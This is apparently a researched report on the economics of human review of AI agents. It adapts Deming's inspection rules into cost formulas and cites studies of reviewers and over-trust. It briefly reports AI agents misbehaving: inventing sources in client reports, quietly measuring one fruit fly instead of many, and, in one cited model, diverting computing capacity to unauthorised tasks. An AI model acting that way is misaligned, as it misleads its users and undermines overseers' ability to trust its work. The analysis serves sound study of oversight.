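# Human Review of AI Agents as a Source of Reliability or a Pure Cost

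## What do the two views of human review claim?

Human review of AI agents means a person checks what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and can accept, correct or reject it. Firms now give agents work that employees used to do, such as writing software or preparing documents for clients, and each firm must decide how much of that work a person should review. Researchers disagree about how this review affects profit. Some treat it as quality control that saves more money than it costs. Others treat it as something that holds back production and that firms will drop once they can.

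A consulting report illustrates the choice. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that Deloitte's Australian firm had written for about $290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a law professor there with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book and some of the academic papers in the references did not exist, and a quotation from a federal court judgment was invented. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). It also published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and maintained that the findings stood.

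Paoli does not report whether anyone at Deloitte had checked the references, or how much of the drafting the software did. Suppose an agent searches for sources, writes the report, attaches it to an email and is ready to send it. A partner could read it carefully first, including the footnotes, but that would take days of a senior person's time while the client waits. Sending it unread would save those days but expose the firm to the risk of a refund and bad press.

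All of the Big Four accounting firms, including Deloitte, have now been caught publishing such material, according to Constantin (2026) in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*. PwC was the fourth, and one of its made-up sources had a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams. Of the users surveyed, 62% believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and 85% said they spent half an hour or more checking AI-generated material before it went to a client. These figures rest on users' beliefs and recollections, and Macabacus may have a commercial interest in the results. If they are roughly right, finance firms are spending time on review and still suffering errors.

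### Agents, and four ways to check them

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from a Singapore government body, identifies the common features as some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. Acting matters most for the economics of review, because an agent may already have sent its mistake to a client, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody uses it. A useful definition of an AI agent is therefore an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act as well as answer.

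Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user of an agent delegates discretion as well as labour. The agent decides how to do the job, and the user may not see which shortcuts it took.

The strictest form of review requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, permanently deleting data and sending communications, which covers the client report. By default, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files freely but asks before it edits one or runs a command. The weakness of this approach is that reviewers can become inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they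 approve.

The more familiar kind of review is reading a finished output, as the partner would read the report. It takes one sitting rather than fifty interruptions, but the reader can miss how the agent got the result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent measured one fly and treated it as representative of the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps, which can itself be a lot of work. In another case Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.

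A firm can also release all of an agent's work without reviewing it first, then check a sample afterwards. Auditing one report in twenty cannot undo an error that has already taken effect, but the firm can learn how often its agent goes wrong and what to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that when people review only aggregate performance, oversight scales well but they notice harm to individuals late.

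Alternatively, a person can watch the agent work and stop it if necessary. This keeps most of the agent's speed, but the person must stay vigilant for long periods, which people are bad at, and needs some signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one.

Firms can mix these forms, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises them to match the mixture to how risky an action is and whether it can be undone. The differences between forms matter for the argument about profit because the two sides do not always have the same form in mind. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. This is a strong objection to requiring approval for everything, but only a weak one to auditing a sample.

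### An input or a tax

One view treats review as an input to production, like inspection in a brake pad factory. An agent's error rate is the share of its outputs that contain an error that matters. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds, and the repair cost is the cost of fixing them. An error that a reviewer misses, or that no reviewer looked for, becomes an escaped error once it takes effect. The loss from an escaped error is the total harm to everyone affected, including the firm's refunds and lost clients and whatever the client and other people suffer from relying on the error. In the reliability-raising case, review prevents more loss than it costs, so it adds value to the output. Dismissing the reviewer then lowers the firm's expected profit, as long as the firm bears enough of the losses.

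On the opposing view, review only adds to the cost of each unit of output. The firm pays for the reviewer's time (the review cost), loses value while finished work waits (the delay cost), and prevents no significant loss. In this pure-cost case, dismissing the reviewer raises profit. This can happen because the agent hardly ever makes a mistake that matters, or because it makes many that the reviewer would miss. In the second case, the firm might do well to find a better reviewer before giving up on review.

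In an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor lean toward the view that human review makes agents more reliable, since they expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, lean toward the view that review is a pure cost, because they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI.

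A paper can give review a name that suggests pure cost and still treat it as a source of reliability. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines a "Verification Tax" for software agents as the total cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework, divided by the cost of generating the code. The paper warns that a low figure can be dangerous if it comes from skipped tests or rubber-stamped reviews, and it recommends cutting the cost of verification only while holding reliability constant.

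Both views can also be right about different work. *UpBench* (2025), which tests agents on labour-market tasks, models the expected value of leaving a task to the AI, adding a human reviewer, or giving the whole task to a person. For low-value tasks, the AI alone is the best option because an error does little damage. Adding a reviewer becomes better as the value rises, and giving the whole task to a person is best for the most valuable or risky tasks. If the model is right, whether review is worthwhile depends on the task, and the useful question is at what levels of value and risk the best option changes.

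A third possibility is that review makes the output worse. A reviewer who strikes out a correct figure or overrules a sound decision commits a false rejection, and the firm pays for both the reviewer and the damage. In an experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76% themselves, so they would have done better to agree with it every time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Humanwashing* (2026) treats this as a reason to be suspicious of the phrase "human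 in the loop", which it compares to greenwashing when promoters use it to make a product look safer or better than it is.

Review can fail without doing that much harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of test items, and that combining their judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own score. This is close to the pure-cost case, because the human contribution was positive but so small that almost any wage would exceed its value.

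An accuracy score counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost a firm more than others. A partner who introduces ten harmless errors and removes one invented court quotation has made the draft less accurate, counted by the sentence, but has probably saved the firm its fee. The people in the lie-detection experiment were also making a decision with a machine's advice, which is not quite the same as checking an agent's finished work. These results establish that review can hurt, but whether it hurts a particular firm depends on which mistakes its reviewers catch and which they introduce.

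### Why the sign matters

The net value of review is what it saves minus what it costs, including the cost of false rejections. If that value is positive, the firm will keep review out of self-interest, and a law requiring it would change little. Otherwise, review depends on a legal duty such as the human oversight required by the EU AI Act, a client who writes review into the contract, an insurer who refuses to cover unchecked work, or an owner who feels morally obliged to keep it.

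A firm's motive for reviewing its agents probably affects the quality of the review too. A firm that profits from caught errors has reason to give its reviewers time and to choose people who know the subject, while a firm that reviews only because a rule requires it gains by making the review as quick as the rule allows. IMDA advises organisations to track how often their reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because rare overrides or fast responses may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a low override rate may also mean that the agent is very good, and it is hard to tell which from outside the firm.

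Self-interest reliably leads a firm to keep worthwhile review only if the firm knows how often its agents make mistakes. A firm that over-trusts an agent, believing it errs less often than it does, may drop review that saved more than it cost.

### Paying whom?

Much of the argument over whether human review is worth its cost doesn't specify for whom. The answer can differ for society, for the firm that deploys the agent, and for that same firm once its rivals have stopped reviewing. Suppose that reviewing a client report costs $1,000, including the reviewer's time and the delay, and prevents an average of $3,000 in losses to everyone affected. Society then gains $2,000 per report on average. Whether the firm gains depends on its share of the loss. If its share is one fifth, it spends $1,000 to save $600 and is better off without the reviewer. If its share is half, it saves $1,500 and is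 better off keeping the reviewer.

Now suppose the firm's rivals drop review, deliver two days sooner and charge less, and that keeping review costs the firm an average of $800 per report in profit from clients who leave. Review that used to earn the firm $500 per report now loses it $300, although the reviewer is as good as before. Competition could also make review more profitable. After a competitor is publicly embarrassed, clients might pay extra for a report that somebody has read.

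The gap between what review is worth to society and what it is worth to the firm is easy to find in practice. Deloitte gave back part of a fee, while the department had a faulty document on its website for more than two months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern in which companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) tell companies that verification is "a primary production technology" and a source of advantage, but they also argue that, as agents outpace the people who could check them, deploying unverified systems becomes rational for a company while society bears the risk. These positions are compatible because the benefit of review to a company differs from its benefit to society.

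*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that firms always buy too little checking and that more would benefit everyone. In its model, AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to a task their owners never authorised, and owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Because the agents give some weight to profit, they then have less reason to do that work. Adding verification to the same AI capacity therefore does not necessarily raise human welfare, but a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can. The result does not carry over directly to a partner reading a report, because verification in the model acts on an agent's incentives. It does show that society's gain from checking cannot be calculated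 from a single firm's accounts, since the effect on wages appears only when many firms verify more at once.

Separating the questions also narrows the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and Kulveit and colleagues on the other. An uncontrolled agent may be a bad investment for a firm considered alone, and strict oversight may still put that firm at a disadvantage against rivals that have relaxed theirs.

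## When does checking an AI agent's output pay for itself?

Factories faced a similar question decades before firms had AI agents. A television maker that buys circuits from a supplier can test each one on arrival, or it can install them all untested and repair the sets that fail. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, gave a rule for choosing. The break-even defect rate is the cost of inspecting one item divided by the extra cost of letting a defective one through. Under Deming's rule, the manufacturer inspects every item if the share of defective items is above that rate and none if it is below.

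In *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming describes a television maker that spent 30 cents testing each incoming circuit. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, so testing could pay only if more than one circuit in 100 was bad. The firm's records showed one or two bad circuits in 10,000. Testing wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, and with 60 circuits in a set, the waste came to nearly a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

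The reasoning carries over to an AI agent. Let q be the agent's error rate, r the review cost, L the loss from an escaped error and k the repair cost. If a reviewer finds every error, a reviewed output costs the firm r + q·k on average, while an unreviewed one costs q·L. The net value of review, N, is the difference:

N = q·(L − k) − r

Review breaks even when q equals r / (L − k). The formula subtracts the repair cost k from the loss L because an error still costs something to fix when a reviewer finds it early. In another of Deming's examples, a car maker can test an engine for $20. Repairing a bad engine costs $40 at that point and $1,000 once it is part of the power train. Catching a bad engine early therefore saves $960, so the test pays for itself if more than one engine in 48 is bad.

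If a firm chooses which outputs to review at random, its best policy is to review all of them or none, which economists call a corner solution. When it leaves a share a unreviewed, its average cost per output is q·k + (1 − a)·r + a·q·(L − k). This is a straight line in a, so its lowest point is at one end. For example, if reviewing one output saves $10 on average, reviewing the next saves another $10, and the firm has no reason to stop halfway.

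AI reviewers behave much like this. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports 540 separate sessions in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviewed AI-written drafts. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes of work and an escaped error as 600 minutes lost, so a full check saved time on average once the error rate passed 4.5%. Almost every session checked either nothing or everything, and the switch came near that rate. But checking only some of the lines also had value in this experiment, so all-or-nothing was not the best policy. Deming's argument is about how many outputs to review. It doesn't settle how thoroughly to read each one, because the first minutes of reading may catch more errors than the last.

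### From a perfect inspector to a human reviewer

Deming's rule rests on assumptions that suit circuits better than agents' reports. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists several, including that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. Under these assumptions, a bad circuit that gets past the first inspection never reaches a customer, and the firm can calculate its cost from the repair bills. An agent's report may go to the client without a second test, and the loss from an error that reaches the client is much harder to estimate.

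The process also has to be stable. Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, calls it a critical assumption that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches inspection. Deming advises inspecting everything when a process is in chaos. An agent's error rate can jump when its vendor replaces the underlying model or when employees start giving it a new kind of task, so a value of q measured on last year's work may no longer be accurate.

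The simple rule also assumes that the inspector catches every error. Deming reports a case from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, where checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500 on average, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. The break-even rate was one in 2,000, so under that rule the bank should have checked every transaction. But Deming adds that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half and the error rate is one in 1,000, each check prevents an average loss of 25 cents, the same as the cost of the check.

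So the saving has to be multiplied by the catch rate, s, which makes the value of review q·s·(L − k) − r. Halving the catch rate doubles the break-even error rate.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a related rule for software that extracts fields from documents. It replaces the catch rate with the chance that a field is still wrong after review. Review is worth its cost when the software's error rate exceeds that chance plus the review cost divided by the loss from an error. A reviewer with a constant catch rate always removes some errors, however few there are, but one who always leaves one field in 200 wrong will add errors once the software's own error rate falls below that level.

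False rejections need their own term. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, warned that unreliable inspection classes good product as defective and defective product as good. Inspection can also damage the product. In one of his cases, a firm spent 7 cents inspecting each aluminium piece for computer disks and ruined 1% of the pieces in handling. Each piece cost $2, so the damage added about 2 cents to the cost of each inspection. False rejections do similar damage to reports. If they affect a share f of correct outputs and cost w each, they add (1 − q)·f·w to the average cost per output.

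Adding the delay cost, d, gives the full formula:

N = q·s·(L − k) − (1 − q)·f·w − r − d

The only positive term is q·s·(L − k), the loss that review prevents minus the cost of repairs. Under all of these changes, the best choice is still to review either every output or none, as long as errors are independent and reviewing two outputs costs twice as much as reviewing one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes an error that matters in 5% of its reports, and a reviewer finds 70% of those errors. An error that gets through costs $2,000, and repairing one that is found costs $100. The reviewer also spoils 2% of correct reports, which costs $50 per spoiled report. Each review costs $20 in reviewer time and $5 in delay.

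Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.7 × $1,900 = $66.50 of loss per report. False rejections cost 95 cents and the review itself costs $25, so the net value is about +$41. If a better agent makes errors in only 1% of reports, the same reviewer prevents just $13.30 of loss, and the net value is about −$13. Setting N to zero gives the break-even error rate:

q* = (r + d + f·w) / (s·(L − k) + f·w) = 26 / 1,331, or about 2%

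The table varies the error rate, the catch rate and the loss, and keeps everything else the same.

| Error rate (q) | Catch rate (s) | Loss from an escaped error (L) | Net value per report (N) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | $2,000 | +$41 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.70 | $2,000 | −$13 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.35 | $2,000 | +$7 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 0.20 | $2,000 | −$7 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 0.70 | $500 | −$12 | 9.3% |
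| 1% | 0.70 | $20,000 | +$113 | 0.2% |

False rejections cost only about $1 per report here, so review pays for itself roughly when q × s × (L − k) exceeds $26. In the pure-cost case, that product is close to zero because at least one factor is small: q, s, or L − k, which is small when an error costs hardly more after release than before. Someone who thinks review is a pure cost and someone who thinks it raises reliability can accept the same formula and disagree about the numbers.

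False rejections can also determine whether review pays for itself. If the reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of correct reports, at a cost of $1,000 each, the figure in the first row of the table would fall from +$41 to −$6, even though the reviewer still caught 70% of the errors.

Better agents do not necessarily make review obsolete. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% turns review into a loss if the firm keeps giving the agent the same work. If the firm responds by giving it work where an error costs ten times as much, review is worth more than it was before the improvement. (A firm that bears only part of L would enter a smaller figure.)

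The formula uses the error rate for a whole output, and small error rates per step add up. Deming describes a car boot with 70 welded joints. A welder who fails once in 2,100 joints is doing very well, yet about one boot in 30 leaks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar calculation for agents that pass work to one another. If each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and an agent, unlike a weld, may correct an earlier mistake. Still, a low error rate per step is a weak reason to skip review of the finished product.

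A firm that can tell different kinds of output apart should also apply the formula to each kind separately. The formula still calls for reviewing all or none of each kind, so a consulting firm might review every report that quotes a court judgment and no internal meeting notes. Deming did the same for products with many parts, inspecting only the parts whose defect rate exceeds their own break-even rate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) applies the idea to single cases. Its rule estimates what review would save on each case, counting the reviewer's own mistakes, and sends the cases with the largest savings to a person until the budget runs out or the saving reaches zero. Each extra case reviewed then saves no more than the last, so the first reviewer a firm hires is worth more than the tenth.

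N compares a reviewed agent with an unreviewed one, so a positive N does not mean that the firm should use the agent at all. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, compares the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing it. Copying fields out of a document is slow and checking them is quick, so a tool can pay for itself even if people review everything it does. In work that depends on judgement, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding, so a tool that needs full review doesn't pay for itself.

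A firm can also try to improve the numbers it starts with. Deming recalls a calculation in which the cheapest workload for each inspector was 60 items a day, far too few to be practical. The statistician suggested better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and after a trial period the cheapest workload had tripled. A firm whose reviewers miss most errors could similarly try to raise s before it gives up on review. It could also try to lower q until review is unnecessary, which was Deming's goal for factories. Papadakis found cases where full inspection saved money, as the rule predicts, but in several of them the process did not improve enough over a long period, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

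### When errors spread

So far, an error in one output has had no effect on the next. Agents often break this assumption because they work in steps. If an agent misreads a sales figure early in a report, every chart that uses the figure is wrong too, unless somebody checks a step in between. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by writing the average cost per action as

T(a) = r·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

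As before, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews. The expected harm from one unreviewed action is h, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Review in this model is perfect and spoils nothing, so h replaces q·(L − k) in Deming's rule. If β is zero, the cost is a straight line, as in Deming's rule, and the best policy is again to review everything if h is greater than r and nothing otherwise.

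If β is above zero, harm rises faster than the share of unreviewed actions. The curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as a grows, because each action that skips review can both start an error and pass on somebody else's. With β at 1.5, an unreviewed action does two and a half times as much expected harm when nothing else is reviewed as it would if everything else were. The cheapest policy can then lie between the two ends, at

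a* = (r − h) / (2·β·h)

provided that this falls between 0 and 1. The book works out three cases with β at 1.5. For a high-stakes agent, where h exceeds r, the firm should review everything. For a medium-stakes agent, where h is 0.8 times r, a* is 0.08 and the firm should review about 92% of actions. For a low-stakes agent, whose harm the book puts at a third of the review cost, it gives an a* of 0.78, so that the firm reviews about a fifth.

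That last figure is slightly off. A ratio of one third gives 0.67, which means reviewing one action in three, while 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.30. The book also overstates its claim that full autonomy does not pay when harm per action is below the review cost. With β at 1.5, the cheapest policy is to review nothing once h is a quarter of r or less. Review can therefore still be a pure cost given the spread of errors, but only with a much safer agent.

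If the agent with a 1% error rate had a perfect reviewer and repairs were free, each unreviewed action would cost 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 on average, against $25 for review and delay, so without any spread the firm should review nothing. With β at 1.5, reviewing nothing costs $50 per action and reviewing everything costs $25. The optimum is to review about 92% of actions, which costs $24.79. Moving from no review to full review therefore captures nearly all of the gain, and finding the exact share saves only another 21 cents. For this value of β, partial review never beats the better of reviewing everything or nothing by more than 15%, so a firm that follows Deming and picks the right extreme gives up little.

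The model is conceptual, and according to the book, nobody has estimated its parameters. The book suggests logging an agent's actions for a week as a start. The model also doesn't account for where in the sequence the reviews fall, although checking the sales figure before it feeds a dozen charts would presumably do more good than checking the last chart. The argument that more review is worthwhile when errors spread seems arithmetically sound to me, but no firm should set its review rate from these numbers.

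### What the formula omits

The formula treats the error rate as known, but a firm has to estimate it from a record, and a clean record does not mean the rate is zero. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) handles this problem for shipments of parts with Laplace's rule of succession. If the firm starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after n clean outputs the chance that the next one is bad is 1/(n + 2). In the worked example, the agent would need 50 clean reports in a row before this estimate fell below the break-even rate of about 2%. If an escaped error cost $20,000, it would need more than 500. A firm with good test results from elsewhere could reasonably start from a more favourable assumption. But a reviewer who misses three errors in ten will record some bad reports as clean.

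The loss per escaped error, L, is even harder to estimate. Deming thought that nobody could calculate the cost of a defective item once it was on the market, and Baudin says that damage to the firm's reputation dominates that cost. L is also an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 escaped errors cost $500 each and the other one costs $1.5 million. The average is about $2,000, and at a 5% error rate review is worth a net $41 per report. But a firm that releases 1,000 unreviewed reports a year would have a $1.5 million error only about once in 20 years. Until then, its records would show a loss of $500 per error, and review would appear to lose $12 per report. A firm that could not survive a $1.5 million loss should be willing to pay more for review than the average implies.

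Finally, the formula includes only the value of the errors a review catches in that output, but the firm also learns from reviews how often its agent makes mistakes. This is another reason to review some of the work when N is negative. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is in control, and Deming told a client to keep charting the quality of incoming parts whether or not it inspected them all. For the agent with a 1% error rate, reviewing one report in 20 costs an average of 63 cents per report produced. If the error rate rose to 5% and nobody noticed, the firm would be giving up $41 on every report.

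## How much checking should a firm buy, and from whom?

The formula for the net value of review assumes that a firm buys either a full review or none. But a partner can skim a client report for five minutes or spend the afternoon on it, and a longer reading catches more errors. Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, models this choice in *Counting the Bandages*, using a theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

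### The best number of minutes

Suppose a report contains one error, and the reviewer's chance of spotting it in the next minute stays the same however long the search has already lasted. The chance of finding the error within V minutes is then

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/m)

where m is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If m is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. Each extra five minutes catches the same fraction of whatever is left, so the returns shrink.

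The model counts every cost in minutes of work and leaves out delay and false rejections. After V minutes, one more minute of checking reduces the expected loss by q·(L − k)·exp(−V/m)/m. The reviewer should continue until that saving falls to one minute, which happens at

V* = m·ln(q / q*), with q* = m / (L − k)

If the agent's error rate is below q*, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. q* is again a break-even error rate, but it depends on the time needed to find an error instead of a fixed review cost.

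In Lijo's example, m is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, so q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. It is then worth spending about 12 minutes checking each output from an agent with a 10% error rate. The table applies the same numbers to other agents.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Catch rate (s) | Outputs with an escaped error | Net value of review per output |
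|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 154 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 42 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% | 6 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 0.1 min |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |

The fourth column shows that the same number of errors reach the client whether the agent errs in 3% or 30% of outputs. The reviewer stops once the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute, and that level depends on m, L and k but not on the agent. A worse agent's report takes longer to reach that level. Buying a better agent makes the work faster but leaves its quality unchanged, until the error rate drops below q* and checking is no longer worthwhile.

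A firm could let fewer errors escape by making them quicker to find, for example by having the agent put a page reference beside every figure. Halving m to 2.5 minutes would halve the escape rate to about 0.42%.

The exact results depend on the detection curve. A reviewer might find easy errors quickly and hard ones slowly, so that the chance of finding an error per minute falls as the search goes on. Or the reviewer might need time to understand a report before finding anything, so that the chance rises. *Counting the Bandages* tried one curve of each type. Under both, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate drifted as the agent changed. With the falling curve, the first seconds are so productive that a glance is worthwhile at any error rate, so q* disappears. With the rising curve, a glance is nearly worthless, and the best policy jumps from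 no check to a fairly long one.

The rule for when to stop checking also affects how many errors get through. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through when the agent is better. The share of outputs that pass review with an error is 0.60% when the agent's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%.

### The cost of trusting an agent too much

Reviewers decide how long to check based on the error rate they expect. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of outputs, but its reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer spends 50 seconds on each output instead of the 12 minutes they would spend if they knew the true rate, and 8.5% of outputs go out with an error instead of 0.85%. A manager who looks only at timesheets sees a saving of about 12 minutes per output, but after accounting for the extra errors, the firm has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per output.

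In general, a firm that underestimates the error rate by a factor of g loses m·(g − 1 − ln g) minutes per output, provided the reviewer still does some checking. If the estimate is below q*, the reviewer checks nothing, and the firm loses the whole net value of review shown in the table.

Too much suspicion does much less harm than too much trust. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per output, partly because the extra reading still catches a few errors. A firm that is unsure of its agent's error rate should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

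The detection curve affects how large these losses are, but under any curve, a reviewer who trusts the agent more will never check longer or let fewer errors through.

### Proving that review can stop

A firm can safely stop reviewing when its agent's error rate is below q*, but it can only learn whether this is true by checking the agent's work. If the true rate were exactly q*, the chance of n error-free outputs in a row would be (1 − q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the firm needs that chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/q* error-free outputs in a row. In the example, that is 352. If q* were 2%, the firm would need about 150, three times as many as under Laplace's rule.

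Ordinary review can't replace these audits. Near q*, the best check lasts less than a minute and catches about 15% of errors, so a clean record from such checks shows very little. The firm has to pay for thorough audits, even though they would not be worth their cost as ordinary review. At half an hour each, 352 audits take 176 hours. A firm that writes 200 reports a year would need almost two years to produce that many, and its vendor might well replace the model before then.

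The count also assumes that the audited outputs are independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines records of agents attempting the same tasks many times. Attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 computer-terminal sessions spread over 13 tasks carried only as much information as about 30 independent ones. On a set of web tasks, a standard statistical method approved automatic decisions for 98% of attempts. When the researchers redrew the sample of tasks, the error rate exceeded its limit in 17.5% of draws, although the method is supposed to keep that figure to 5%. Similarly, 352 clean reports for three clients are weaker evidence than 352 reports that are each for a different client.

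### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions in the experiment with AI reviewers described earlier, because an experimenter can control what such reviewers know about the error rate. Each reviewer was a session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and received a brief with nine figures from three companies' recent quarterly filings. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and an escaped error as 600.

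In one set of 120 reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. Reviewers checked more when the rate was higher, as the model predicts, but nearly all of them checked either every line or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual rise. At a 2% error rate, three in four looked up nothing, and from 10% upward all of them checked every line. In separate trials with a fixed number of lookups, reviewers caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup and 48% with three.

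In the test of over-trust, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers told the true error rate of 30% let none of them through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviewers looked up nothing, and nine wrong figures reached the client (22.5% of all briefs). By the time values in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Warning reviewers to treat the agent's claimed record as unverified barely helped, as 26 of 40 described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

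This small study by one author tested one reviewer model on planted errors, with the costs written into the instructions. A reviewer that calculates from those costs is partly just following instructions, and the results are not direct evidence about people.

The experiment also produced, by accident, a case where review was a pure cost. The cheaper model that drafted the briefs, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, Haiku's drafts plus a full review by Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors remained either way. With a break-even rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify skipping the review, and there were 140.

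### What a person adds to a cheaper check

So far, this report has compared human review with no checking at all. Most firms have other ways to check an agent's work, so human review is worth only what it adds to the cheapest of them.

For the agent with a 10% error rate, human review is worth 42 minutes per output. If an automated check that costs almost nothing removes 80% of the errors first, the person faces an error rate of 2%. The best human check then shortens to about 4 minutes and is worth 2.5 minutes per output. If the surviving errors are also harder for people to find, so that m rises to 15 minutes, then q* rises to 2.5%, above the 2% error rate, and human review isn't worth buying. A person who tends to miss the same errors as the software therefore adds very little, even if they would look good working alone.

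### Sending only some outputs to a person

The best checking time depends on the error rate multiplied by the loss, so doubling either adds the same 3.5 minutes. A firm that can tell which outputs are doubtful or high-stakes should spend its reviewers' time on those.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 AI-written sentences that needed fact-checking. Their AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly, so having people decide everything would have been slower and less accurate than using the AI alone. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people judged 71.3% correctly and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people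 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and it rose to 91.3% when those people also saw search results and evidence.

Without the extra evidence, human judgement corrected a net 30 or so sentences. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, that took about 60 hours of work, or two hours per correction. The checking would be worth buying only if a wrong verdict cost the firm more than two hours of a rater's pay. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the result, so a firm should expect a slightly smaller gain.

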